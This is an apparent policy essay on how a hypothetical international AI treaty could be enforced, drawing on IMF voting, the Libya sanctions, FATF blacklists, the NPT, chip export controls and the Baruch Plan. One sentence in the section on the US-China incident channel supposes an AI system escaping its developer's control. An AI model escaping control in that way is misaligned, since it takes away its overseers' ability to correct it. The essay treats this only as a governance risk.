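*Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found a similar pattern at the World Bank among 157 countries between 1970 and 2004. Elected Council members received more projects, even after allowing for economic and political differences, but their loans were no larger. A 2015 study by the same researchers examined up to 314 IMF loan arrangements between 1992 and 2008 and found that Council members had to meet about 30% fewer conditions. The United States could not approve ordinary IMF loans alone, so formal voting power does not fully explain the leniency.

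Extra money during a Council term does not prove that anyone changed a vote. Later work looked at the votes themselves. Vreeland and Dreher argue in a book on the Council that poor countries that vote with rich ones get more aid and loans afterwards. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* adds that, among governments that voted with the United States, friendly ones tended to get American aid directly, while less friendly ones were more likely to get IMF loans, which American voters notice less.

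Loans given as favours are not always bad loans. The World Bank's evaluators have generally rated projects in Council members no worse than others, except in countries that already had heavy short-term debts. But trading a vote for a loan in a treaty dispute would corrupt the finding itself, because the loan has nothing to do with whether someone broke the rules.

### Stone's theory of informal control

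In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone explains how a state can control an organisation without enough votes to do so. Most of the time, members follow the formal rules, which give weaker states more say than their power alone would. When the leading state has a lot at stake, it works around the rules by dealing directly with the organisation's managers and pressing other members to go along. Weaker states tolerate this because the organisation would be worth much less to them if the leading state left. The leading state usually holds back, because the others would lose faith in an organisation whose rules it often overrode.

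In early 1995, for example, the United States wanted the IMF to rescue its neighbour Mexico with a loan of $17.8 billion, then the largest in the fund's history. The board approved it on 1 February. European governments complained that they had been given almost no time to consider it, and several of their directors abstained.

Stone's theory suggests that an enforcing state with a casting vote would probably settle routine ties much as anyone else would and favour itself in the few cases it cared about most, although Stone did not set out to explain tie-breaking votes. The state's overall record could look fair even if it abused the power whenever the stakes were high. Denying it the casting vote would not remove the problem, because it could still put pressure on inspectors and other governments.

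It is less clear whether a formal right is worse than informal influence. Informal pressure takes effort and uses up goodwill, so a state has a reason to save it for important cases. A casting vote takes no effort or goodwill to use. It would also reduce the extra formal say that, on Stone's account, makes weaker states willing to tolerate informal control. But everyone can see a casting vote, and the treaty can require its holder to give reasons.

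Stone's theory also depends on weaker states being able to leave, or at least to stop cooperating. A country that bought all its advanced chips from three treaty members might not dare do either. The theory also works best with one leading state. If the United States and China both expected to override the rules when it mattered to them, they would clash in the same disputes.

A fair criticism of the theory is that it can be made to fit any outcome. If a powerful state accepts a defeat, the theory's defenders can always say that it did not care enough to intervene. Researchers avoid this problem only if they measure the state's stake separately, for example by how much its banks have lent to the country in question.

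### When a chip maker is the accused

Suppose inspectors accuse Corvia, one of the three chip-making states, of the same offence as Belmark. A casting vote would not help Corvia defend itself, because a tied motion normally fails anyway. A veto over findings would be much more useful, because Corvia could block a finding of guilt even if the other 39 members were convinced.

A deciding vote matters more when Corvia is the accuser. If 19 members think Belmark broke the treaty and 21 disagree, Corvia must persuade two of the 21 to change sides to win an ordinary majority, but only one if it has a casting vote. The difference is much larger for the chip ban, which normally takes 27 votes. If Corvia could break deadlocks, it could impose the ban with 14, including its own. The aid studies suggest that a rich state could buy some of those votes, and a chip maker could offer chips as well as money.

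The veto record shows that powerful states protect themselves and their friends, but it doesn't show how often they would punish rivals if they could, which is the other half of the objection.

The treaty could make Corvia abstain in its own case. Judging by Article 27(3), such a rule should cover both findings and penalties, and treat any state named in a complaint as a party. Rivals might then file weak complaints to take away Corvia's vote, so the ban on voting should apply only to the case in question.

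If the accused state abstained, its allies and competitors would still vote. The United States was usually not the accused when it vetoed draft resolutions about Israel, its ally. If the deciding vote passed to Delmont and Estria, the other two chip makers, they would be judging a direct competitor.

### Comparing like cases

Few casting votes are on record, but one case shows how they can damage trust in a court. The president of the International Court of Justice may break ties among the judges. In 1966 the judges split 7 to 7 over a case that Ethiopia and Liberia had brought against South Africa's rule in Namibia, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, used the casting vote to dismiss it. Many African and Asian governments distrusted the court for years afterwards. A single case cannot show bias, though, and half the judges had already voted for the same result.

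The board of the IAEA, the nuclear agency, is a better example because its members vote on whether states have broken technical rules. In 2004 the agency reported that South Korea, an American ally, had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance. In September 2005 it found Iran non-compliant by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. India voted with the United States while the two were negotiating a deal on civilian nuclear technology, and the American ambassador later publicly warned that the deal could fail if India did not oppose Iran again.

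These cases look like favouritism, but they could also reflect how serious the conduct was, since Iran had hidden a much larger programme for much longer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could remove the countries' names from many such files, ask independent experts which ones showed a breach, and compare the answers with how powerful states voted. If those states were as strict with allies as with rivals over conduct the experts judged equally serious, the objection would be much weaker. If they were lenient only when an important ally or their own industry was at risk, Stone's theory would fit better than a claim of constant bias.

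## Whether states obey rules they had little say in

Other governments might ignore a state's decision even if it used its deciding vote fairly. Critics of rule by a few states claim that governments cooperate less with decisions they had no part in, so the few have to spend more on inspections, rewards and threats. This claim is about sociological legitimacy, the belief that a body has the right to make rules, whereas Buchanan and Keohane asked when a body actually has that right.

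Governments can withhold cooperation by breaking a rule or by failing to help punish a state that breaks it. For example, Belmark could break the limit on training runs, and the other members could let traders resell chips to a company there.

### The flight ban on Libya

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. American and British investigators accused two Libyan agents. When Libya refused to hand them over, the UN Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country in March 1992. It froze some of Libya's foreign assets in November 1993. The United States, Britain and France sponsored the sanctions, but every UN member had to apply them.

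Most did at first, according to Hurd (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*. From 1994 Libya offered to let a Scottish court try the two men in the Netherlands, and the United States and Britain refused. Libya told other governments that the Council was punishing it before any trial, and that the dispute belonged in court. Unauthorised flights slowly became more common. Then, in 1998, events moved quickly:

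- **8 to 10 June:** The Organization of African Unity (OAU), which included nearly every African state, met in Burkina Faso. Its leaders resolved to stop applying the sanctions from September unless the United States and Britain accepted a trial in a neutral country by July. For religious travel, emergency aid and the OAU's own business, they stopped at once.
- **24 August:** The United States and Britain accepted a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law.
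- **September:** Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali and the Central African Republic flew planes to Tripoli for the anniversary of Libya's revolution.
- **29 October:** The Council extended the sanctions but offered to suspend them as soon as Libya handed over the suspects, as Mail & Guardian's *UN reinstates Libya sanctions* (1998) reported.

Libya handed over the two men in April 1999, and the Council suspended the sanctions.

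The African leaders objected partly to how the Council had decided. Their resolution, the Organization of African Unity's *The Crisis Between the Great Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya and the United States* (1998), says the sanctions broke the abstention rule in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, though that rule does not cover sanctions. The leaders also complained of heavy human and economic losses in Libya and other African countries.

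Hurd argues that the open defiance changed American and British policy. The Council cannot make governments apply sanctions, and if many ignored those on Libya, they might ignore later ones too. Canada's ambassador said that the Council could not lead without a "followership", and was losing it over Libya. *UN Lockerbie sanctions against Libya crumble* (2015), a blog post about the case, also credits the OAU's resolution and similar ones from the Arab League and other groups with the change.

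The dates fit this account, since the two governments gave way about eleven weeks after the OAU's threat. The September flights came too late to have caused the change. But support for sanctions often fades with time, whatever the procedure. Hurd replies that Libya's legal arguments made it easier for African governments to defect, because they could claim to be defending international law. Libya also used money. The Gambia sent a flight in September, reportedly to thank Libya for paying its overdue UN contributions. The United States and Britain still got most of what they wanted, including the trial.

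African states also had some say. Three of them were on the Council when it unanimously passed its first resolution on Libya in January 1992. The sponsors had held the draft back for a month until Cuba and Yemen, two likely opponents, left the Council. They could have won the vote anyway, so they evidently thought the appearance of wide agreement would help them later.

### Students who voted for a fine

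Experiments can separate the effect of having a say from the effects of money and old loyalties. For *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman paid 276 Brown University students to play a game in anonymous pairs. If both players cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both refused, each earned 40. If only one refused, that player earned 60 and the other earned 10, so each player earned more by refusing, whatever the other did.

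After ten rounds, the students voted in groups of four on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. The fine made cooperation worthwhile only for a player at least 94% sure that the other would cooperate too. The computer then randomly determined whether a group's votes counted. If they didn't, it randomly determined whether the fine applied. The students knew whether their votes had counted.

These are the shares who cooperated in the first round with the fine:

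| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

The bottom row overstates the effect of voting, because groups that chose the fine contained more people who liked it. The first row avoids this by comparing only students who voted for the fine. They cooperated much more when the fine came from a vote.

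Students who had voted against the fine cooperated no more when a majority vote imposed it than when the computer did. Some of them cooperated more a few rounds later, partly because they kept meeting enthusiastic supporters of the fine. Only 48 students were in this position, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result weakens the case for majority voting, because the governments most likely to break a rule are the ones that voted against it, and the vote had the least effect on students who had done the same.

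A later experiment helps explain when voting matters. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, confirmed the earlier result with a new statistical method. They then paid people to add up two-digit numbers, for either a fixed sum or a payment per correct answer. People who had voted for payment per answer solved no more problems than people who had it imposed on them. In this task each person's pay depended only on their own work, whereas in the first game it depended on what someone else did. A limit on AI training is more like the first game, because few governments would hold back their own companies unless they expected rivals to do the same.

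### Choosing the punisher in Uganda

In *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) tested whether it matters who chooses the enforcer. The participants were 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives, according to F1000's *Legitimate authority?* (2011). They played a game in which each could keep some money or put it into a shared pot, which grew and then paid out to everyone. A monitor could punish people who gave too little. Some groups elected their monitor and others got one by lottery.

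Farmers responded more to an elected monitor. In a second paper on the project (2012), Grossman and Baldassarri found that farmers who deferred to the monitor in the game also cooperated more in their real cooperatives. That makes it less likely that the game measured only how people behave in games.

*Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which group members could give their power to punish to someone else. Cooperative members who disliked punishing gave it to those who were willing. Their groups kept cooperating, while groups in which everyone kept their own power did not. This supports letting member states choose their enforcers, who could still be the strongest states.

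Another result is more favourable to the enforcing states. In Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, groups left the punishing to their strongest member without a vote or any transfers, even when that member lost money by it. People may therefore accept a strong enforcer without being asked. But the offence in these games was obvious to everyone, so the strongest member never had to settle a dispute like the one over Belmark's two runs.

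Punishment seems to work better when more people agree on it. *Punishment*, a research review, cites nine studies in which punishment promoted cooperation more when people had to agree on it. It also notes that many laboratory studies do not report how many people punished each offender, which makes the effect of agreement hard to measure.

### From people to governments

None of these results transfers easily to states. The students were playing for about 25 dollars, had no history with each other and could not leave the game to join another. A government may face an election, an arms race or a company that employs thousands of people. The government that votes for a treaty may also be out of office by the time the treaty becomes a burden, and its successor will feel less bound by the vote. Each vote matters a good deal in a group of four, but one vote among 40 or 193 seldom changes the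 result.

Surveys cover real international bodies, though they measure opinions and not obedience. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg gave people in four countries different descriptions of such bodies. People had more confidence in bodies with fair and open procedures, and in bodies that got good results. More of these qualities affected confidence in economic bodies than in security ones. If that pattern holds for AI, a fair voting rule may raise confidence less in a treaty on dangerous systems than in one on trade in AI services.

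People trust some likely enforcers of AI rules much more than others. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. A council run by the United States and China would therefore start with little public trust outside those two countries. But Pew did not ask how an international body should vote, and people might distrust these governments just as much if each had only one vote.

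Evidence about governments is scarcer. In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council* (2015), Martin Binder and Monika Heupel studied what states said about the Council in General Assembly debates between 1991 and 2009. Criticism far outweighed praise, and most of it concerned the Council's procedures rather than its results. Yet governments kept competing for its elected seats. Criticizing takes little effort, and a government that thinks a body unfair may still want to belong to it.

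### A blacklist that changed other countries' laws

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the best evidence against the claim. The G7 set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its roughly 40 members decide by consensus, and its recommendations are not legally binding. More than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them, though most have a say only through regional bodies.

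In June 2000 the FATF published a list of 15 uncooperative places. It added eight more the next year, and by October 2006 all 23 had changed enough to be removed. It now keeps a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their faults and a "black list" of the worst cases.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Julia Morse explained that an FATF listing warns banks everywhere that a country is risky. Banks then check the country's customers more closely, delay payments or stop lending, and local banks press their government to change the law. Morse found that listed countries made the financing of terrorism a crime sooner than others did. For example, the FATF listed Thailand, which is not a member, in 2010 and moved it to a harsher list in February 2012. Thailand passed a law criminalizing terrorist financing a year later and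 was removed from the list in June 2013.

Grey listing by the FATF can put heavy pressure on a country. In a 2021 IMF paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that it reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of the country's GDP. The FATF's members bear little of this cost, because private banks enforce the listing to protect their own business.

Countries with less say may even have obeyed more. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe how their researchers posed as customers and sent some 7,400 emails to firms in 182 countries, asking to set up anonymous companies. FATF rules require such firms to identify their customers. Firms in tax havens did so more often than firms in rich countries like the United States and Britain, which had helped to write the rules. The most likely reason is that the havens,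 unlike the rich countries, had felt the threat of the blacklist.

However, a government can pass a law without enforcing it. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did too little to apply them. Blacklisting also has little effect on countries that banks already avoid, such as Iran and North Korea, which have been on the blacklist for many years.

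Despite its success, the FATF also had to respond to objections about its procedure. Directors of the IMF and the World Bank disliked a club of rich countries blacklisting outsiders, and in 2002 the FATF agreed to stop adding names in return for the two lenders' help with assessments. It resumed large-scale public listing only after the G20, which includes India, Brazil and South Africa, called for it in 2009. Since then it has put several of its own members on the grey list, including Turkey and South Africa.

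### The unequal nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is openly unequal. It lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any and must accept inspections. Any amendment needs the agreement of all five nuclear states. Even so, the treaty has 191 members by the UN's count, which includes North Korea despite its announced withdrawal in 2003. Only India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined.

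The other members received several things in return:

- The right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a promise of help with it.
- A promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- Some assurance that their neighbours were not building a bomb, since inspectors would check them too.
- A second decision. The treaty would last 25 years, and a majority of members would then choose whether to extend it.

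States without nuclear weapons had to bargain for some of the terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft of 1967 had no time limit, and Italy was among the allies that objected. West Germany and others feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian plants to inspectors. The treaty therefore shows that states will accept unequal duties, but it does not show that they will do so without a say in the terms.

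In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent without a vote. In exchange, the five promised to conclude a ban on nuclear tests, and the conference called for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban has still not taken effect, and the zone does not exist. Once the treaty was permanent, the other members could no longer threaten to let it expire, which had been their best means of holding the five to their promises.

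Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have nevertheless obeyed it. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Many members never wanted a bomb, so they gave up little by obeying. Fear of punishment also helped. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from seeking nuclear weapons. Most of the states that went ahead anyway had few ties to the United States to lose.

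### The failed review of 2026

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and adopt a final document only by consensus. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without one. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a sentence in the draft saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran would not accept it, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward.

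The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail, which Viet called "disastrous for this regime". The United States blocked agreement in 2015 over the Middle East zone, and Russia did so in 2022 over a Ukrainian power plant that its troops had occupied. The members without nuclear weapons, as a group, did not cause any of the three failures. The states allowed nuclear weapons have thus been more willing than the others to let the review fail. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. That might produce more agreed documents, but members can hardly review a security treaty without discussing the regions where they feel least safe.

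*The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that members were still divided six months later over all three parts of the original bargain, which were disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The treaty stays in force without a final document, but a member's withdrawal would do it more harm. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026) reports that the chair of the parliament's national security committee said parliament would quickly pass a law to withdraw if the country's leaders decided to. At the conference, Iran complained mainly that nuclear-armed states had attacked sites under inspection. A member can therefore accept a treaty's inequality for decades and still lose faith in the treaty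 because it fails to provide the promised security.

### When pressure is enough

The three cases differ in ways that help explain their results:

| | Flight ban on Libya | Financial blacklist | Nuclear treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every state with an airport | Mainly banks in large financial centres | Each member, and the few suppliers of nuclear technology |
| How visible breaches are | Very, and some states advertised them | Missing laws are obvious, but weak policing is not | Inspectors find some, sometimes years late |
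| Cost of obeying | Small for most states, larger for Libya's neighbours | Small for a new law, larger for real policing | Small for states that don't want a bomb, large for those that feel threatened |
| Alternatives | Libya could use any airport that would take its planes | Little can replace dollar banking | Few other suppliers |

Pressure works best when a few states or companies can impose the penalty themselves. The FATF could rely on banks in New York and London to punish Thailand, without help from African or Asian governments. The flight ban on Libya, by contrast, depended on its neighbours, who sympathised with it and had little to fear from the Council. If the three chip makers punished Belmark by refusing to sell to it, they could at first ignore how most other members felt. They would need those members' help once traders began buying chips in one country and reselling them in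 another.

An enforcer can punish only the breaches it knows about, so pressure tends to produce changes outsiders can see, such as a new law. Honest policing is harder to see and depends more on whether local officials believe in the rule. Under the AI treaty, outsiders could probably spot a huge new data centre. They would have more trouble learning whether a company's second training run built on its first, and might depend on local officials willing to look. Openness can also help governments that defy a rule, because it shows others that they would not be alone. The flights to Tripoli, for example, carried no important cargo, but their organisers wanted everyone to know about them.

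Consent and pressure are both less reliable ways to get a state to obey a rule when it has a lot to lose by obeying. A government that thinks its survival is at stake may break a rule it voted for, and may put up with sanctions for decades, as North Korea has. Having a say in a rule probably matters most when a government has a moderate amount to lose and might either obey or refuse.

An alternative supplier weakens pressure directly because the target can buy from it instead. An alternative forum, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, weakens pressure more slowly. It cannot supply the chips a government has been denied, but it can give that government a respectable reason to disobey, as the OAU's resolution did for the states that flew to Tripoli.

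### Testing the claim on new members

The FATF offers a good test because it sometimes admits countries that had been following its rules from outside, as it did with Indonesia in October 2023. Researchers could repeat the undercover emails every few years, in new member countries and in similar countries still waiting to join. If having a say improves obedience, firms in the new members should start to check their customers more carefully than firms in those still waiting. The researchers would have to start well before admission, since countries improve their laws to get in, and compare countries that depend equally on foreign banks.

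To find out whether a lack of say makes rules harder to enforce, researchers would also need to measure the effort that enforcement takes. They could compare sanctions that the Security Council ordered with similar ones that the United States and the EU imposed alone, and record how much other countries' trade with the target fell and how many threats and favours it took. If both kinds of sanctions cut trade equally and took as many threats and favours, the claim would be wrong for penalties. If the Council's sanctions did better only where many countries had to cooperate, a fair vote would do less for a treaty whose penalties depended on three chip makers than for one that relied on customs officers in all 40 member states.

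## Which states could enforce AI rules, and whether they agree

The three chip makers in the hypothetical treaty have the same kind of power, so they could easily act together. About a dozen real governments have different ways to enforce AI rules, and the two strongest disagree about whether global rules should exist.

### Who holds which means

| Means | Main holders | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
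| Designing the best AI chips | United States, far ahead of China | American designers depend on factories abroad |
| Computing capacity | United States, then China | A state controls only the data centres on its territory or in its companies' hands |
| Making chips | Taiwan, with memory from South Korea | Both depend on the United States for their defence |
| Chipmaking machines and materials | Netherlands, Japan, United States | Existing factories and chips keep working for years |
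| Rare-earth metals | China | Other countries can open mines, but slowly |
| Market access | European Union, United States, China | It affects only companies that want to sell there |
| Financial sanctions | United States, European Union | They do little to states already cut off from Western banks |
| Force | United States, China, Russia and a few others | An attack on a nuclear power could start a nuclear war |

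Most advanced AI chips come from a chain of companies in several countries. Nvidia designs them in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Japanese companies supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

A state that controls an irreplaceable step in chipmaking can stop new production without other states' help. The Netherlands could do so by blocking sales of ASML's machines. A ban on selling finished chips is harder to organise, because the target can buy from any seller that doesn't join the ban. American law can also restrict what factories in other countries make. In 2020 the United States barred foreign companies from using American technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

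Taiwan may be the hardest enforcer to include in a treaty, because it has no seat at the UN and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It belongs to the WTO as a "separate customs territory", and an AI treaty could admit it on the same basis, though China might object.

The European Union has power over AI companies because they want to sell to its customers. Its AI Act lets the European Commission fine companies that offer general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. But in August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. The United States could therefore use its own means of enforcement to weaken Europe's.

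### American and Chinese computing power

In early 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers, and China had about 15%. The gap is wider between their largest sites. According to *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) in November 2026. Epoch AI, which estimates computing capacity partly from satellite images, put that at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

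The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records in August 2024 was a Google site with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger is therefore about as large as the world's largest site was 27 months earlier. The largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would be about 3% of the largest site's capacity if the doubling continued.

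A country can also spread its chips across many sites, so its total chip output matters more than any one building. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying these gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power. By 2028, Nvidia's memory lead should shrink to 11 times, while its lead per gigabyte should grow to nine times. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei.

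### How far export controls have worked

Export controls explain much of this gap. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan limited exports of chipmaking machines in 2023, and the United States restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the American think tank CFR, argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

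The controls had gaps, though. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the first limits. TSMC made large numbers of processors for an intermediary, and they ended up in Huawei's products. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies have also rented computing power abroad, which the rules largely allowed.

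Chinese developers have also adapted. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that relying on Huawei chips delayed the training of a model by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes some of the difficulty with Chinese chips to unreliable and poorly documented software. But by December 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, DeepSeek said that newer Huawei chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models. Running a finished model is usually easier than training one, so export controls probably still hinder the running of models less than they hinder the large training runs that a treaty would limit.

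China could also retaliate, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports in response to American tariffs. According to SemiAnalysis, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to restore the supply of Chinese materials. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a stronger chip. CFR calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its chip restrictions again just before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026.

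So chip controls can slow even the second-strongest AI power, and they would slow a country like Belmark, which has no chip industry, even more. But Washington has tightened and loosened them while bargaining over trade. If it cut off a country for breaking an AI treaty, other governments would have reason to suspect another motive, and the target might expect to get the controls lifted by offering concessions.

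Controlling the supply of chips also gives Washington limited knowledge of how people use them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information, such as from checks on customers' identities. Without that knowledge, a state can still refuse to sell chips, but it cannot judge whether someone has broken a limit on training.

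### Whether Washington and Beijing agree

On 23 September 2026, France convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A few days later, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN. The United States and China disagreed again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

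Their interests probably explain much of this. The United States leads in AI and would give up the most under a common limit. China is behind and can expect many developing countries to vote with it at the UN. Neither position shows how either government would respond to an actual ruling. For example, China could welcome UN oversight in general and still reject a finding against a Chinese company.

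The two governments did agree on some things in 2026:

- **September, Washington:** They set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese government called it AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by quoting both statements. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, channel, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.
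- **November, Shenzhen:** Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance adds that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety.

Before the Shenzhen summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the summit, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as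 trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

The incident channel is useful because either government can use it without accepting the other's judgement. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, a prompt warning could stop the other government from mistaking the result for an attack. But as of mid-November, public statements had not covered who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government has promised to let anyone else rule on whether its companies behaved safely.

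### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Sources differ on who did. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI of Japan. The Dutch list of countries is probably more reliable, since the Dutch government signed the call.

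The signatories promised to work on common methods for testing advanced models, publish non-sensitive findings, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control. National authorities would set or recognise the safety standards. The text contains no common limit, penalty or way to settle disputes between signatories. CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power.

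The signatories on the Dutch list include two states with substantial control over chipmaking, the Netherlands and Japan, but they did not promise to use that control. South Korea and Taiwan are on neither list.

### When the tie-breakers disagree

Suppose the treaty lets Corvia and Delmont, the two strongest chip-making states, jointly settle any tie. The 40 members split 20 to 20 over whether Belmark broke the limit. Corvia says it did, because its companies compete with Belmark's, while Delmont, which sells to Belmark, says it didn't. The treaty now needs another rule for when Corvia and Delmont disagree.

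If Corvia and Delmont must both agree, the motion fails and nothing happens, just as it would have without them. Giving Estria, the third chip maker, a vote would produce a decision, but Estria would then decide every case on which the other two disagree. That is hard to justify by its power to enforce, since it is the weakest of the three. Corvia might also pressure Estria to vote its way. If the treaty instead lets each state act on its own view, Corvia stops selling chips to Belmark while Delmont sells it more.

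Corvia and Delmont, the tie-breakers, might agree on most disputes and still disagree on most of the ones they have to settle. Suppose they take opposite sides in only ten of 100 disputes. Each brings its allies, and eight of those ten votes tie. In the other 90, most members follow them, and only two votes tie. The tie-breakers would then disagree in eight of the ten cases they had to settle.

A shared deciding vote works better when both powers want to stop the same country. In 2017 the United States and China voted together in the Security Council for several rounds of sanctions on North Korea, despite their rivalry. They might also agree, perhaps through the council that Scher and colleagues propose, to stop a small state or a criminal group from building a dangerous model.

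### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to solve this problem for atomic weapons in 1946, when only the United States had them. American officials and scientists proposed an international authority to control every dangerous step, from uranium mines to reactors. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added a demand about punishment, telling the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the controls worked.

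Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months, and the Security Council would keep its veto. Moscow had good reason to fear majority votes, because it could count on only Poland among the commission's 12 members. A majority friendly to the United States could have found the Soviet Union guilty and ordered a punishment while the Americans still had the only bombs.

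The gap narrowed a little that autumn, when the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto need not apply to inspectors' daily work, though it would still cover what the Security Council did afterwards. This resembles how the IAEA's board and the Council divide the work today. But the Americans held to their demand. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's proposals in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

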